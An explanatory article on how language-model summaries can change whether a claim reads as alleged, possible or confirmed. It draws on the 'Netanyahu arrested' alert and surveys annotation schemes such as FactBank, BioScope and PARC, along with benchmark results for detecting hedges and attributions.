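# Do language models preserve whether a claim is alleged, possible or confirmed when they compress text?

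## What does it mean for a summary to change the standing of a claim?

On 21 November 2024, an iPhone feature that summarises notifications with AI shortened a New York Times report to two words, "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, who had not been arrested.

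A journalist posted a screenshot of the alert, which the BBC could not independently verify, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise and simplify news, research papers and medical reports, and phones and office software now run them without users asking. The error in the alert is a familiar one, because a summary can get the person and the subject right and still be wrong about how far things have gone or how sure anyone is. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, a paper about checking what AI systems store as memories, calls what is lost a claim's "epistemic standing".

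A claim's standing is whether a text presents it as confirmed, probable, possible, alleged by someone, denied or left open. "The drug works", "The drug may work", "The manufacturer says the drug works" and "The drug does not work" have the same topic and nearly the same words, but they differ in standing.

### Hedges, attributions and two ideas from linguistics

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" in "The drug may work", or verbs like "suggest" and "appear". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of a lost hedge in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A radiology report mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a widened space behind a patient's breastbone. A small language model paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease outright, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too early.

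An attribution tells the reader whose claim it is. In "The manufacturer says the drug works", the attribution is "the manufacturer says", and the manufacturer is the claimant. Negations ("does not") and conditions ("if patients take it early") also affect a claim's standing. A marker is any wording that affects standing, and the source text is the text that a model shortens, rewrites or stores.

Hedges and attributions express what linguists call epistemic modality and evidentiality. Epistemic modality is how likely or certain the speaker thinks something is, as in "John may be at home". Evidentiality is how the speaker knows it, as in "John is reportedly ill". Many linguists have treated evidentiality as a type of epistemic modality. In a 1986 book on mood and modality, F. R. Palmer listed speculation, deduction, hearsay and appearance together as four ways for a speaker to avoid presenting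 something as fact.

De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, argues that a speaker's evidence for a claim is separate from her confidence in it. Suppose someone sees a light on in John's house. She can say "John is at home", "John must be at home" or "John may be at home". Her evidence is the same each time, so her choice of verb shows only how confident she is. Speakers can also mark their evidence for a claim without expressing doubt about it. Kashaya Pomo, a language of northern California, has grammatical markers for how the speaker knows something, and speakers present the claims they mark as certain and true. The Iquito language has a suffix meaning roughly "it is said", which casts no doubt on the claim.

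De Haan's view is more useful for judging summaries because it separates losing a hedge from losing a source. A reader who doesn't see the original "may" believes the claim too strongly, while one who doesn't see "prosecutors say" also can't judge the claim properly, since she no longer knows whom to ask or what interest they had in making it. Hedging and attribution do overlap in practice. The Dutch verb *moeten* can mean either "must be" or "is said to be", and many English readers hear some doubt in a bare "he says".

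Attributions are also easy to lose in English, which has no grammatical markers of evidence and relies on separate words. A writer can delete "reportedly" from "John is reportedly ill" and still have a grammatical sentence. Of the 418 languages covered in De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, 237 do have grammatical markers of evidence. Turkish, for example, uses verb endings. *Ahmet geldi* means that Ahmet came and the speaker saw it, while *Ahmet gelmiş* means that he came and the speaker did not see it. A writer cannot simply delete the ending, because it also carries the past tense.

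### The steps of a criminal case

Changes of standing are unusually easy to see in crime reporting because the law divides a case into named steps. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Procedures* describes the federal sequence, and the department's *Criminal Justice Process* adds what an appeal court can do after a conviction. Someone who reports any one step is asserting that one event has happened.

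| Step | What a report of it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Agents are gathering evidence about a possible crime | Whether there was a crime, and whether anyone will face charges |
| Warrant | A court has authorised an arrest | Whether police will ever hold the person |
| Arrest | Police have taken the person into custody | Whether a grand jury will indict |
| Charge | A grand jury has found probable cause and issued an indictment | Guilt, since the law presumes innocence |
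| Trial | Prosecutors are trying to prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt | The verdict |
| Conviction | A jury or judge has found the defendant guilty, or the defendant has pleaded guilty | The sentence and any appeal |
| Quashed conviction | A court has set the conviction aside | Whether the defendant did it, and often whether a new trial will follow |

Replacing one of these steps with another is a stage change. Moving to a later step is never safe, because most of the steps that can follow a warrant, for example, may never happen. Moving to an earlier step is safer but can still introduce an error. A conviction implies an earlier charge, but it does not imply a trial, because defendants can plead guilty. A charge does not imply an arrest, because a grand jury can indict someone the police have not yet found.

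At the International Criminal Court (ICC), an arrest warrant already contains charges, which judges must later confirm. When it announced the warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the ICC (2024) reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that he and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister, bore criminal responsibility for several crimes. It referred to their "alleged conduct" and left the admissibility of the cases for a later stage. The standing of the claims also varied by crime, since the judges found reasonable grounds for the crime against humanity of murder but could not determine that all the elements of extermination were present.

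The same announcement first describes the crime with the qualification "reasonable grounds to believe", but a later paragraph omits it and states that the two men "are also responsible for inflicting great suffering". A careful reader applies the earlier qualification to the later sentence. A summary that copied only the later sentence would present the claim as confirmed, even though the quotation was exact.

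Charges can remain unconfirmed for years after a court issues an arrest warrant. In August 2026, 21 months after the warrants were issued, Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* complained that prosecutors showed no sign of seeking to confirm the charges. On the second anniversary of the warrants, Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер* ("The prime minister who can hardly travel") noted that neither man named in them had ended up in The Hague.

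The grouped alert that contained "Netanyahu arrested" also contained "Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned", and there the model gave the correct legal stage. The Illinois Supreme Court had overturned the actor's conviction for staging an attack on himself and lying to the police about it. *Jussie Smollett's conviction in 2019 attack on himself is overturned* (O'Connor and Tareen, 2024) reports that the court overturned it because he should not have faced charges a second time after reaching a deal with prosecutors. The ruling did not address his claims of innocence. "Smollett cleared" would have been shorter, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the court believed him.

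### Four things that can happen to a claim

The four short summaries below are based on the same invented sentence: "Prosecutors charged Keller, a charity's treasurer, with fraud on Tuesday, saying he had moved donations into his own account."

- The marker is gone: "Charity treasurer moved donations into his own account."
- The stage is different: "Charity treasurer convicted of fraud."
- The certainty is lower: "Prosecutors may charge charity treasurer with fraud."
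- A claim is missing: "Prosecutors charged a charity's treasurer with fraud on Tuesday."

Dropping "saying" turns the prosecutors' allegation into the summariser's own statement, and "convicted" replaces the source's accusation with a verdict. Both are inflation, a change that makes a claim sound more certain than it did in the source text. "May charge" is deflation, which makes a claim sound less certain. The charge was the only thing in the sentence that nobody disputed, so a donor who reads that it might happen is also misinformed, even though the wording looks cautious.

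The summary without the donations is different because, although it is less informative than the source, everything in it follows from the source. Dropping a marker such as "prosecutors say" is also literally an omission, but it needs separate treatment because the claim that remains does not follow from the source. "A and B" implies A, so a summary can cut B and still state A safely. "Prosecutors say that A" does not imply A, and neither does "possibly A" or "A, if the witness is right". A summary that drops the marker and keeps the claim therefore leads the reader to believe something the source gave her no grounds to believe, with no gap in the text to make her suspicious.

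Omission can still mislead. If the source text had also reported that Keller denied the charge, a summary that kept the charge but dropped the denial would be unfair to Keller even though every word was accurate. Omission also complicates scoring, because a system can avoid inflating claims by leaving them out. Kwon therefore reports both the share of source texts from which a memory system stored nothing and the share of its entries that raise a flag.

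### Standing, truth, invention and calibration

Whether a summary preserves a claim's standing depends on how it compares with its source, not on whether the claim is true. Suppose a report says that Keller, a charity treasurer, has been charged with moving donations into his own account, and a summary says "Charity treasurer moved donations into his own account." If a jury convicts him next year, the claim will look true, but the summary will still have been a bad one. Its readers had only the prosecutors' word for the claim when they read it, and didn't know that. Similarly, a summary that repeats "officials say the bridge is safe" from its source is faithful even if the bridge falls down the next day.

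Losing a marker such as "alleged" is a different fault from inventing content, which researchers usually call hallucination. The BBC complained to Apple about invented content in another alert from the same feature, which stated that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. A lost marker is harder to spot because the claim really is in the source. In Kwon's example, an AI agent is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026", and a later step gives Alice access she never had. Kwon holds that nothing here was hallucinated. That seems slightly too generous, since "promoted" need not mean "administrator" and the added detail contributes to the access error. But if the system had stored only "Alice was promoted this morning", every word would have come from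 the source and the record would still have omitted that the claim was hearsay.

A stage change, such as reporting an arrest warrant as an arrest, is closer to invention than dropping a hedge is. The source describes no arrest, so a checker that looks for unsupported events has a fair chance of catching "Netanyahu arrested". It is less likely to catch a change from "may cause" to "causes".

Calibration is the related idea most easily confused with standing, because both concern confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model has strong evidence that a drug works, and someone asks it to summarise an early paper in which the researchers wrote that the drug "may help". A calibrated answer to "Does it work?" would be a confident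 yes. The summary should still include "may help", because the reader wanted to know what the researchers had concluded.

Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, and their definition shows why. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source text).

A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation, regardless of whether the claim is true or whether the model believes it. The formula works better for hedges than for attributions. If a summary replaces "prosecutors say" with "police say", c may not change even though the claim is now attributed to the wrong people.

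### Why short texts lose markers

Markers such as "alleged" are easily lost when space is tight because they are short, rarely carry the topic, and in English can usually be removed without making the sentence ungrammatical. Someone shortening a story about an arrest warrant to fit a phone screen keeps the name and the most newsworthy word, "arrest". Kwon observes that engineers tune compression systems for task accuracy, speed and length, and that a system can do well on all three while discarding who made a claim and how sure they were.

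Shortening a text does create pressure to drop the words that show a claim's standing, but that pressure is easy to exaggerate. "ICC orders Netanyahu's arrest" is four words long and still correctly describes the stage of the case. In longer texts, dropping these words saves little. Belem and colleagues counted about 1.5 markers of certainty per 100 words in a set of scientific findings, so deleting every one would shorten the text by a couple of per cent. The figure was nearly 5 in their radiology sentences, but they had picked half of those because they contained a marker. They also found that models made claims sound more certain when paraphrasing single sentences with no instruction to be brief, and differences in length did not fully explain this.

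## How do annotators record whether a text presents an event as real?

To show that a summary changed a claim's standing, a researcher first needs a record of the original standing. Linguists have made such records by hand since the 2000s. They call the property event factuality, meaning whether a text presents an event as having happened, and with what certainty, according to the author or someone the author cites. Like standing, factuality doesn't depend on whether the event really took place.

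*FactBank* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) labels every event in 208 news reports, both for the author and for each person the author cites. Later researchers have mostly built on this collection or disputed it.

### How FactBank labels an event

Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, told annotators to find the event, work out who takes a position on it, and then decide what that position is.

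An event is a single word, usually a verb but sometimes a noun such as "arrest". The annotator restates it as a sentence without negations or hedges, so "He had no message from Baghdad" becomes "He had a message from Baghdad". This helps annotators avoid the common mistake of judging the original sentence and calling it a fact that there was no message, when the question is whether the author presents the message as real.

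The author is a claimant, or "source" in annotation papers, for every event in the text. Verbs such as "say", "think", "know" and "deny" introduce other claimants. Readers know these claimants' views only through the author, so the annotator records "prosecutors, according to the author" rather than "prosecutors". In "The newspaper reported that AT&T said it would double its assets", the only claimant committed to the doubling is AT&T, according to the newspaper, according to the author. The author does not even vouch that AT&T said this. If the verb were "discovered" instead of "reported", the author would vouch that AT&T said it, but still not that the doubling would happen.

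The label combines how certain the claimant is with polarity, which is whether she holds that the event happened or that it did not. A claimant who doesn't know, or takes no position, is uncommitted. The table gives each label's share of the corpus, as counted in *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012), and how well two annotators agreed on it, as measured in *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2012). An agreement of 1 would mean that both annotators used the label in exactly the same places.

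| Label | What the claimant holds | Share of labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | It certainly happened, or will | 57.6% | 0.93 |
| PR+ | It probably happened | 2.7% | 0.57 |
| PS+ | It possibly happened | 1.7% | 0.56 |
| CT− | It certainly did not happen | 3.2% | 0.83 |
| PR− | It probably did not happen | 0.4% | 0.46 |
| PS− | It possibly did not happen | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| CTu | She knows whether it happened, but the text doesn't reveal the answer | 0.1% | not given |
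| Uu | She doesn't know, or takes no position | 34.2% | 0.88 |

To choose between labels, annotators imagine the claimant continuing the sentence and ask whether she would contradict herself:

- "... but it didn't happen" makes sense only if she was uncommitted.
- "... but it probably didn't happen" also makes sense if she called the event possible, and clashes if she called it probable.
- "... but possibly it didn't happen" makes sense even after "probably", and clashes only if she was certain.

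FactBank has 9,488 events and 13,506 labels, because an event gets one label for each claimant. The text's author is a claimant for every event, so about 4,000 labels record other claimants' views. Annotators double-labelled 30% of the events and reached a kappa of 0.81, which is high for this sort of judgement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For comparison, *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) cites an earlier scheme with five levels of certainty, whose annotators reached a kappa of 0.15, and 0.41 after stricter instructions.

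Annotators rarely confused a fact with a claim the author only reported, but they often disagreed about "probable" and "possible". A method built on these labels should therefore be fairly reliable at detecting when a summary turns a reported claim into a fact, but much less reliable at detecting when it turns "possibly" into "probably".

Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer because the text is ambiguous. One sentence in the corpus concerns authorities who want to question a woman who allegedly travelled with a suspect, "according to an investigator". The investigator may be the source only for the claim that she travelled with the suspect, or also for the claim that the authorities want to question her. Saurí and Pustejovsky examined the disagreements in a tenth of the corpus and found that about two thirds were real ambiguities of this kind.

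### Two sentences worked in full

The first invented sentence is "Prosecutors said the mayor may have taken bribes." It has two events, "said" and "taken".

| Event, restated | Claimant | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors said something about the mayor | The author | Certain (CT+) |
| The mayor took bribes | Prosecutors, according to the author | Possible (PS+) |
| The mayor took bribes | The author | Uncommitted (Uu) |

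The author states in her own voice that prosecutors spoke, so she presents the saying as certain. The prosecutors could have added "but he probably didn't" without contradicting themselves, though not "but he didn't", so they present the taking as possible. The author is uncommitted about the taking, because she could continue with either "and he did" or "but he didn't".

These labels also show what each deletion does:

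- "Prosecutors said the mayor took bribes" has lost the hedge. The prosecutors move from possible to certain, and the author stays uncommitted.
- "The mayor may have taken bribes" has lost the attribution. The author moves from uncommitted to possible, and the prosecutors disappear.
- "The mayor took bribes" has lost both, and the author is now certain.

So FactBank separates the same two losses as de Haan's distinction between evidence and confidence. FactBank's annotations also show when a change of verb alters who is committed to a claim. In their 2012 article, Saurí and Pustejovsky list how common verbs affect the certainty of the verb's subject and of the author. With "say", the subject is certain and the author is uncommitted, while with "know" both are certain. A summariser who changes "Prosecutors say the mayor took bribes" to "Prosecutors know the mayor took bribes" therefore keeps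 the attribution but presents the crime as fact.

The second sentence is "A court issued a warrant for his arrest."

| Event, restated | Claimant | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A court issued a warrant | The author | Certain (CT+) |
| His arrest is a fact | The author | Uncommitted (Uu) |

The court is not a claimant here because it has authorised an arrest without taking a view on whether one has happened. The closest case in Saurí's guidelines is "The UN ordered Iran to halt its nuclear activities", where the author does not commit to whether Iran halted them. The continuation test gives the same result for the arrest, since the author could go on to write that police arrested the man a month later or that he died abroad without being arrested.

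Saurí asked annotators to judge event nouns only as of the present, and "arrest" is a noun here. Uncommitted seems the better label, because nothing in the sentence rules out that police have already arrested him. An annotator who assumes that police wait for the warrant might argue instead that the arrest has certainly not happened yet.

If a summary of this sentence reads "He was arrested", one label has changed from uncommitted to certain. The source text already mentions the arrest, so a checker that tests only for a mention will miss the error. It has to test whether the source text presents the arrest as having happened.

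A summary that turns "Prosecutors charged him with taking bribes" into "He was convicted" has added an event, which is a different kind of error from changing an event's label. The source contains a charge and the alleged taking of bribes, but no conviction, so the conviction has no source label to compare. A checker needs to look for added events separately from comparing the labels of events that appear in both texts.

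An incidental sentence in the source can determine which of the two errors a summary is counted as making. Crime stories often include a line like "If convicted, he faces ten years in prison." FactBank's annotators treat an event in an if-clause as uncommitted, so a source with that line does mention a conviction. A summary that wrongly says he was convicted then counts as changing the event's label rather than inventing the event. Anyone counting how often models make each error should expect some cases to be classified for reasons that have little to do with the model.

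### The cost of reading one sentence at a time

Saurí imposed two rules that keep the labels consistent but make them harder to apply to whole documents. Annotators had to treat all sources as equally reliable, so they could not trust experts who said China cannot contain bird flu more than China, which said it can. They also had to ignore the surrounding sentences and their own knowledge of the world.

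One article in the corpus discusses Iraq's invasion of Kuwait throughout and ends with "Iraq said it invaded Kuwait because of disputes over oil and money." The rules require annotators to mark the author as uncommitted on whether the invasion happened, even though no reader of the article would think she doubted it.

The same rule can also make a claim seem more certain than it is in the full document. In the International Criminal Court's announcement about Benjamin Netanyahu, the later sentence that omits "reasonable grounds to believe" would count as certain. A summary of a whole document must be compared with the whole document, but FactBank has no procedure for combining the labels of several sentences.

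### Coarser labels and numerical scores

Other researchers have used simpler labels, which usually made annotation cheaper but less detailed. Diab and colleagues (2009) recorded only the author's view, using three labels that de Marneffe and colleagues describe. "GM has laid off workers" and "GM will lay off workers" express committed belief. A modal such as "may", or a reporting verb such as "say", makes the belief non-committed. Wishes, questions and commands are labelled "not applicable". Annotators agreed on 95% of a 10,000-word corpus, though that figure, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance.

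Three labels are too few for checking summaries. "Prosecutors said the mayor may have taken bribes", "Prosecutors said the mayor took bribes" and "The mayor may have taken bribes" all get the label "non-committed belief". A summariser could therefore drop either "Prosecutors said" or "may" from the first sentence without changing the label, which would change only if it dropped both.

A different line of work replaced labels with numbers. Lee and colleagues (2015) paid crowd workers to score events from −3, certainly did not happen, to +3, certainly did. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, then released UDS-IH2, a dataset of 27,289 events from blogs, emails, reviews and other everyday English, nearly three times as many as FactBank has. Two people judged each event. They answered whether, according to the author, it had already happened or was happening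 now, and how confident they were in that answer on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is

score = ¾ × average confidence, if the event happened,

score = −¾ × average confidence, if it did not.

Agreement on the first question was 84%, or a kappa of 0.66.

Both questions cause problems when an event has not happened yet. If two raters read "A court issued a warrant for his arrest" and are fully confident that no arrest has happened so far, the arrest scores −3, the same as in "Police never arrested him". The score therefore loses FactBank's distinction between "not yet" and "never". "GM will lay off workers", which FactBank and Diab's scheme both treat as certain, should also score negative, because the layoffs are still to come.

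The confidence rating also records how sure the rater is, not how sure the author is. A rater who is sure that "may" leaves the matter open has no good way to record that. She has to answer yes or no and then report low confidence, which makes a clear statement of uncertainty look like an unclear sentence.

CommitmentBank, by de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019), has a narrower focus on projection, in which an author remains committed to a clause even though the verb above it is negated or questioned. "The mayor did not know that his aide took bribes" still presents the bribes as fact, while "The mayor did not say that his aide took bribes" does not. A model that swaps one verb for the other will add or remove an accusation. Like most of these datasets, CommitmentBank records only the author's view, so it can't show whether a summary preserved the prosecutors' position.

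### Should the labels follow the words or the reader?

FactBank's annotators had to set aside what they believed about the people quoted. Ordinary readers don't do this, and de Marneffe and colleagues wanted to know how much difference it makes. They took 642 sentences from FactBank, deliberately over-representing events labeled probable or possible, and asked ten crowd workers per sentence whether the event did or will happen. The workers could use whatever they knew.

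At least six of the ten readers agreed on 500 of the sentences. For events labeled probable or possible in FactBank, the readers mostly chose the same label. But of the 156 events in those 500 sentences that were labeled uncommitted in FactBank, readers labeled 94 certain to have happened and only 21 uncommitted.

The gap comes mostly from reporting verbs. All ten readers were certain that a finance chief had resigned when his company said so, and nine of ten were certain that US Air Force pilots had played "cat and mouse" with Iraqi planes when the pilots said they had. De Marneffe and colleagues argue that writers often use a reporting verb to show where information came from, while expecting readers to believe it. On their view, "said" leaves the matter open only in its dictionary meaning, so a system that labels every reported event as unknown gets the newspaper's meaning wrong.

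De Marneffe and colleagues also found that on a quarter of the 642 sentences, two different labels each got at least three of the ten readers' votes. When the White House said it would do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions, five readers thought compliance probable and five were uncommitted. De Marneffe and colleagues conclude that an event often has no single correct label, and that annotations should record how all the votes were distributed.

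Saurí had anticipated part of this in her guidelines, which discuss a report in which Slobodan Milosevic's son said that his father had been murdered in detention. Milosevic's followers might take that as fact and others might think it utterly false, so a label that depends on who is reading would reflect the annotators' views as much as the text.

De Marneffe and colleagues have the better case for describing how people understand news, but Saurí's approach is safer for checking summaries. If the source text is "Prosecutors said the mayor took bribes" and the summary is "The mayor took bribes", raters who trust prosecutors would call the bribes certain in both texts and find nothing wrong. The mayor's supporters would see a large change. The summariser made the same deletion either way, so its score should not depend on who rates the summary.

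Readers' judgements still help decide how much a deletion matters. In FactBank's terms, shortening "The company said its finance chief resigned" to "Finance chief resigned" also changes the event from uncommitted to certain, but few editors would object, since a company knows who works for it. A prosecutor's accusation is different because the other side disputes it. In the resignation and Air Force pilot examples, the speakers are describing their own affairs, so these examples don't show that readers take criminal allegations as fact.

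### How well language models assign the labels

By 2019, models trained on these datasets appeared to perform well. *Graph based Neural Networks for Event Factuality Prediction using Syntactic and Semantic Structures* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Nguyen and Dou, 2019) reported an average error of 0.31 points on FactBank, with labels converted to the scale from −3 to +3, and 0.73 on the more varied UDS-IH2. The errors differ partly because news is full of plain facts. Rudinger and colleagues point out that a system can do well on the news datasets by always guessing +3.

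Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, tested BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and were also unimpressed by high scores. BERT did well on most datasets by exploiting surface patterns that often accompany particular labels, but it failed on cases that require reasoning about what the author meant.

All these systems learned from labelled examples and predicted only the author's view. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested general-purpose language models on the full FactBank task without training them for it. They prompted the models with an explanation of the guidelines and instructions to find the events, identify the claimants and assign labels, reasoning step by step. In a second version, a small model trained on FactBank marked the events first, which improved the scores of all seven language models. The scores below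 come from this second version. They are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missing and surplus answers. An answer counts only if the claimant, the event and the label are all correct.

| Model | All claimants | The author | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o1 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |
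| o3-mini | 65.5 | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 58.8 | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| Best earlier model trained on the task | 69.5 | 76.6 | not reported |

Three of the seven beat the best trained model on both measures where a comparison is possible. These models are nearly two years old, and current ones are far more capable at most things, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. The gap between the last two columns is still worth examining because it is so wide.

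Nested claimants are the hard part, and working out who holds the view is harder than judging how certain they are. Murzaku and Rambow sorted the errors that DeepSeek R1, the best model here, made on nested claimants. In 123 cases it had the wrong claimant, in 77 it missed an event, in 73 it marked an event that FactBank does not count, and in only 53, about one in six, it gave the wrong label.

In their 2012 article, Saurí and Pustejovsky tested De Facto, an older system that applies hand-written rules about verbs, hedges and negations. They supplied the events and the people mentioned from manual annotation, so De Facto only had to link them and work out the labels. It scored 80 out of 100 across all claimants. Its test differs too much from those of the language models for a direct comparison, but both suggest that the labels are manageable once someone has established who is speaking.

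Some of the 123 claimant errors may be harmless. FactBank has strict conventions about which word stands for a person. If a sentence mentions Wong Kwan and then reads "he thought it was a great deal", the correct claimant is "he", not "Wong Kwan". Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to FactBank's format, but pronouns still caused errors. The score of 25 therefore probably understates how well R1 could tell a reader who said what.

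Other claimant errors are serious. R1 often attributed a quoted person's view to the author, which is the same mistake a summariser makes when it drops "prosecutors said".

The wrong labels also tend to treat uncertain events as real. Murzaku and Rambow single out cases where R1 answered "true" or "probable" for an event that the text left open, such as the buying in "Mary offered to buy an apple". De Facto's most common error was similar, with 226 of the 804 cases labeled uncommitted marked as certain. An offer to buy, like a warrant for an arrest, refers to something that may never happen. A model that treats the offer as a purchase may well treat the warrant as an arrest, and would then fail to flag a summary that made the same mistake.

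## How are hedges and attributions marked and found in text?

FactBank's labels record each claimant's position on an event, but not which words convey it. In another tradition of annotation, annotators mark each hedge or attribution where it occurs, together with the text it affects. These marks are useful for studying summaries because a summariser usually changes a claim's standing by deleting or swapping a few words.

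### A hedge and the words it governs

For hedges, the best-known collection of this kind is BioScope. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, had linguists annotate more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Here is one of the radiology sentences:

> Mild bladder wall thickening [**raises the question of** cystitis].

The words in bold are the cue, the annotators' term for a marker. The brackets enclose its scope, the text that the cue makes uncertain. The thickening is outside the brackets, so the radiologist is reporting it as fact. Cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder, is only a possible explanation. A summary can state the thickening without a hedge, but not the cystitis.

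Annotators made each cue as short as possible and each scope as long as possible. They marked only "likely" in "most likely", but marked two cues in "may indicate", with one scope inside the other. Where a scope ends depends on grammar. The scope of a verb such as "suggest" runs to the end of its clause, while the scope of an adjective in front of a noun usually covers only that noun phrase. In "possible pyelonephritis with elevated fever", only the pyelonephritis, a kidney infection, is in doubt.

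In some sentences, it is unclear where a hedge's scope begins or ends. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease" may describe a disease that is mild in either case, or one that is mild only if it is viral. The annotators chose the wider scope in such cases, so a scope can include words that nobody doubts.

A program can't find cues just by looking words up. "Appear" is a hedge when it means "seem", but not when larvae "appear" two days after their siblings. "Cannot be excluded" contains a negation but expresses a possibility. "Or" was a hedge in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports, where it often separates rival diagnoses, but in only 9% in the abstracts.

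People find the task fairly hard too. Vincze and colleagues' two annotators scored 84.0 out of 100 for agreement on hedge cues in radiology reports and 77.6 in full papers. Their agreement on the exact boundaries of the cues' scope was 81.9 in radiology reports and 62.5 in full papers.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

In 2012 Szarvas and colleagues extended this kind of annotation to encyclopedia articles and news, and divided the cues into four subtypes. The invented sentences below all concern the same claim.

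| Subtype | Example | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The drug may prevent strokes. | Whether it does |
| Doxastic | The manufacturer believes the drug prevents strokes. | Whether the manufacturer is right |
| Investigation | The trial examined whether the drug prevents strokes. | What the trial found |
| Condition | If patients take it daily, the drug prevents strokes. | Whether it works for patients who skip days |

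A careless summariser could shorten any of these sentences to "The drug prevents strokes." This would distort the investigation sentence most, because it contains a question and no answer. Kwon, who used these annotations to test a checker for AI memories, counted epistemic and doxastic cues as hedges, handled conditions separately and excluded investigation cues as research framing. A checker for research summaries should probably include investigation cues, since a summary that turns a trial's question into its result adds a finding that the source doesn't contain.

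The doxastic example is also an attribution, and BioScope has no mark for the manufacturer.

### Claimant, cue and content

Annotators mark three parts of an attribution. In "Prosecutors said the mayor took bribes", the claimant is "prosecutors", the cue is "said" and the content is "the mayor took bribes". The content can range from a single word to several sentences. The claimant can be missing, as in "It is alleged that the mayor took bribes".

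Pareti released PARC 3.0, a collection of about 20,000 attributions, in 2016. Its annotators agreed closely on where an attribution's three parts begin and end, but less closely on whether a passage contained an attribution. *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* (2018), by Newell and colleagues, introduced PolNeAR, a corpus of 1,008 political news articles. Its annotators marked beliefs and attitudes as well as statements, so "The senator hopes the bill will pass" counts as an attribution even if the senator never said so.

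Attribution labels identify the claimant but not how certain the claimant is. Lek, de Groot and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications*, quote a sentence that appears in both the PARC and FactBank corpora: "Earnings were hurt by disposal of operations in its restructuring, Reed said." PARC's annotators marked Reed as the claimant, "said" as the cue and the rest as content. FactBank's annotators labeled the harm to earnings as certain for Reed and uncommitted for the author. If the sentence ended with "Reed suspected", PARC's annotators would mark the same claimant and content, but Reed would no longer be certain. A summariser who replaced "suspected" with "said" would still include a claimant, a cue and the content, but would overstate Reed's certainty.

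### How well programs find the cues

The main early test was a competition among 23 teams at the 2010 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the competition. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Find the sentences in biology papers that contain a hedge | 86.4 |
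| Find the sentences in Wikipedia that contain a "weasel" | 60.2 |
| Mark each hedge in biology papers and its exact scope | 57.3 |

Wikipedia's editors use the term "weasel words" for phrases that sound informative but are vague or have no stated source, such as "Some people claim", "experts say", "allegedly", "widely" and "legendary". The best system for finding sentences with these phrases missed almost half of them. This poor result is more relevant to news summaries than the good biology score, because vague attribution is common in news.

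The score for scope is low partly because the marking was strict. A system that marked the right words but included one extra bracketed citation got no credit. The winning score is also not far below 62.5, the agreement between BioScope's two annotators on scopes in full papers. But the annotator with more experience of scientific text scored 89.7 against the final, corrected version, so most cases did have a right answer.

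These systems predate modern language models, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Kwon's tests from August 2026 suggest that hedges and attributions are still hard to find, at least with simple tools. On held-out text, word lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Kwon attributes the difference to English having a small, stable set of ways to say "not" but no complete list of ways to sound unsure or to credit someone else. On samples of 200 sentences per task, a language model that judged one sentence at a time found 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, while the word lists found 62% and 45% on the same sentences.

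### Labels for a patient's medical problems

Clinical researchers often label claims directly. The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition on extracting information from hospital records, used six labels for medical problems. The examples here are invented.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | The X-ray shows **pneumonia**. |
| Absent | There is no sign of **pneumonia**. |
| Possible | The shadow may be **pneumonia**. |
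| Conditional | She gets **chest pain** when she climbs stairs. |
| Hypothetical | Come back if you develop a **fever**. |
| Someone else's | Her mother had **breast cancer**. |

Someone checking a summary needs something close to this. If a record contains only the last sentence and a summary lists breast cancer among the patient's diagnoses, the label has changed from "someone else's" to "present", whichever words the summariser deleted.

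The labels are too coarse for some cases. Each mention of a problem gets only one label, so the label for "Her mother may have had breast cancer" can show that the diagnosis is uncertain or that it concerns her mother, but not both. No label marks a problem that only the patient reports, or one that is over. ConText, an older program described in *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*, has a "historical" category for past problems. Summaries need that distinction too, since a doctor will treat pneumonia from five years ago differently from pneumonia today.

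### Whose uncertainty is it?

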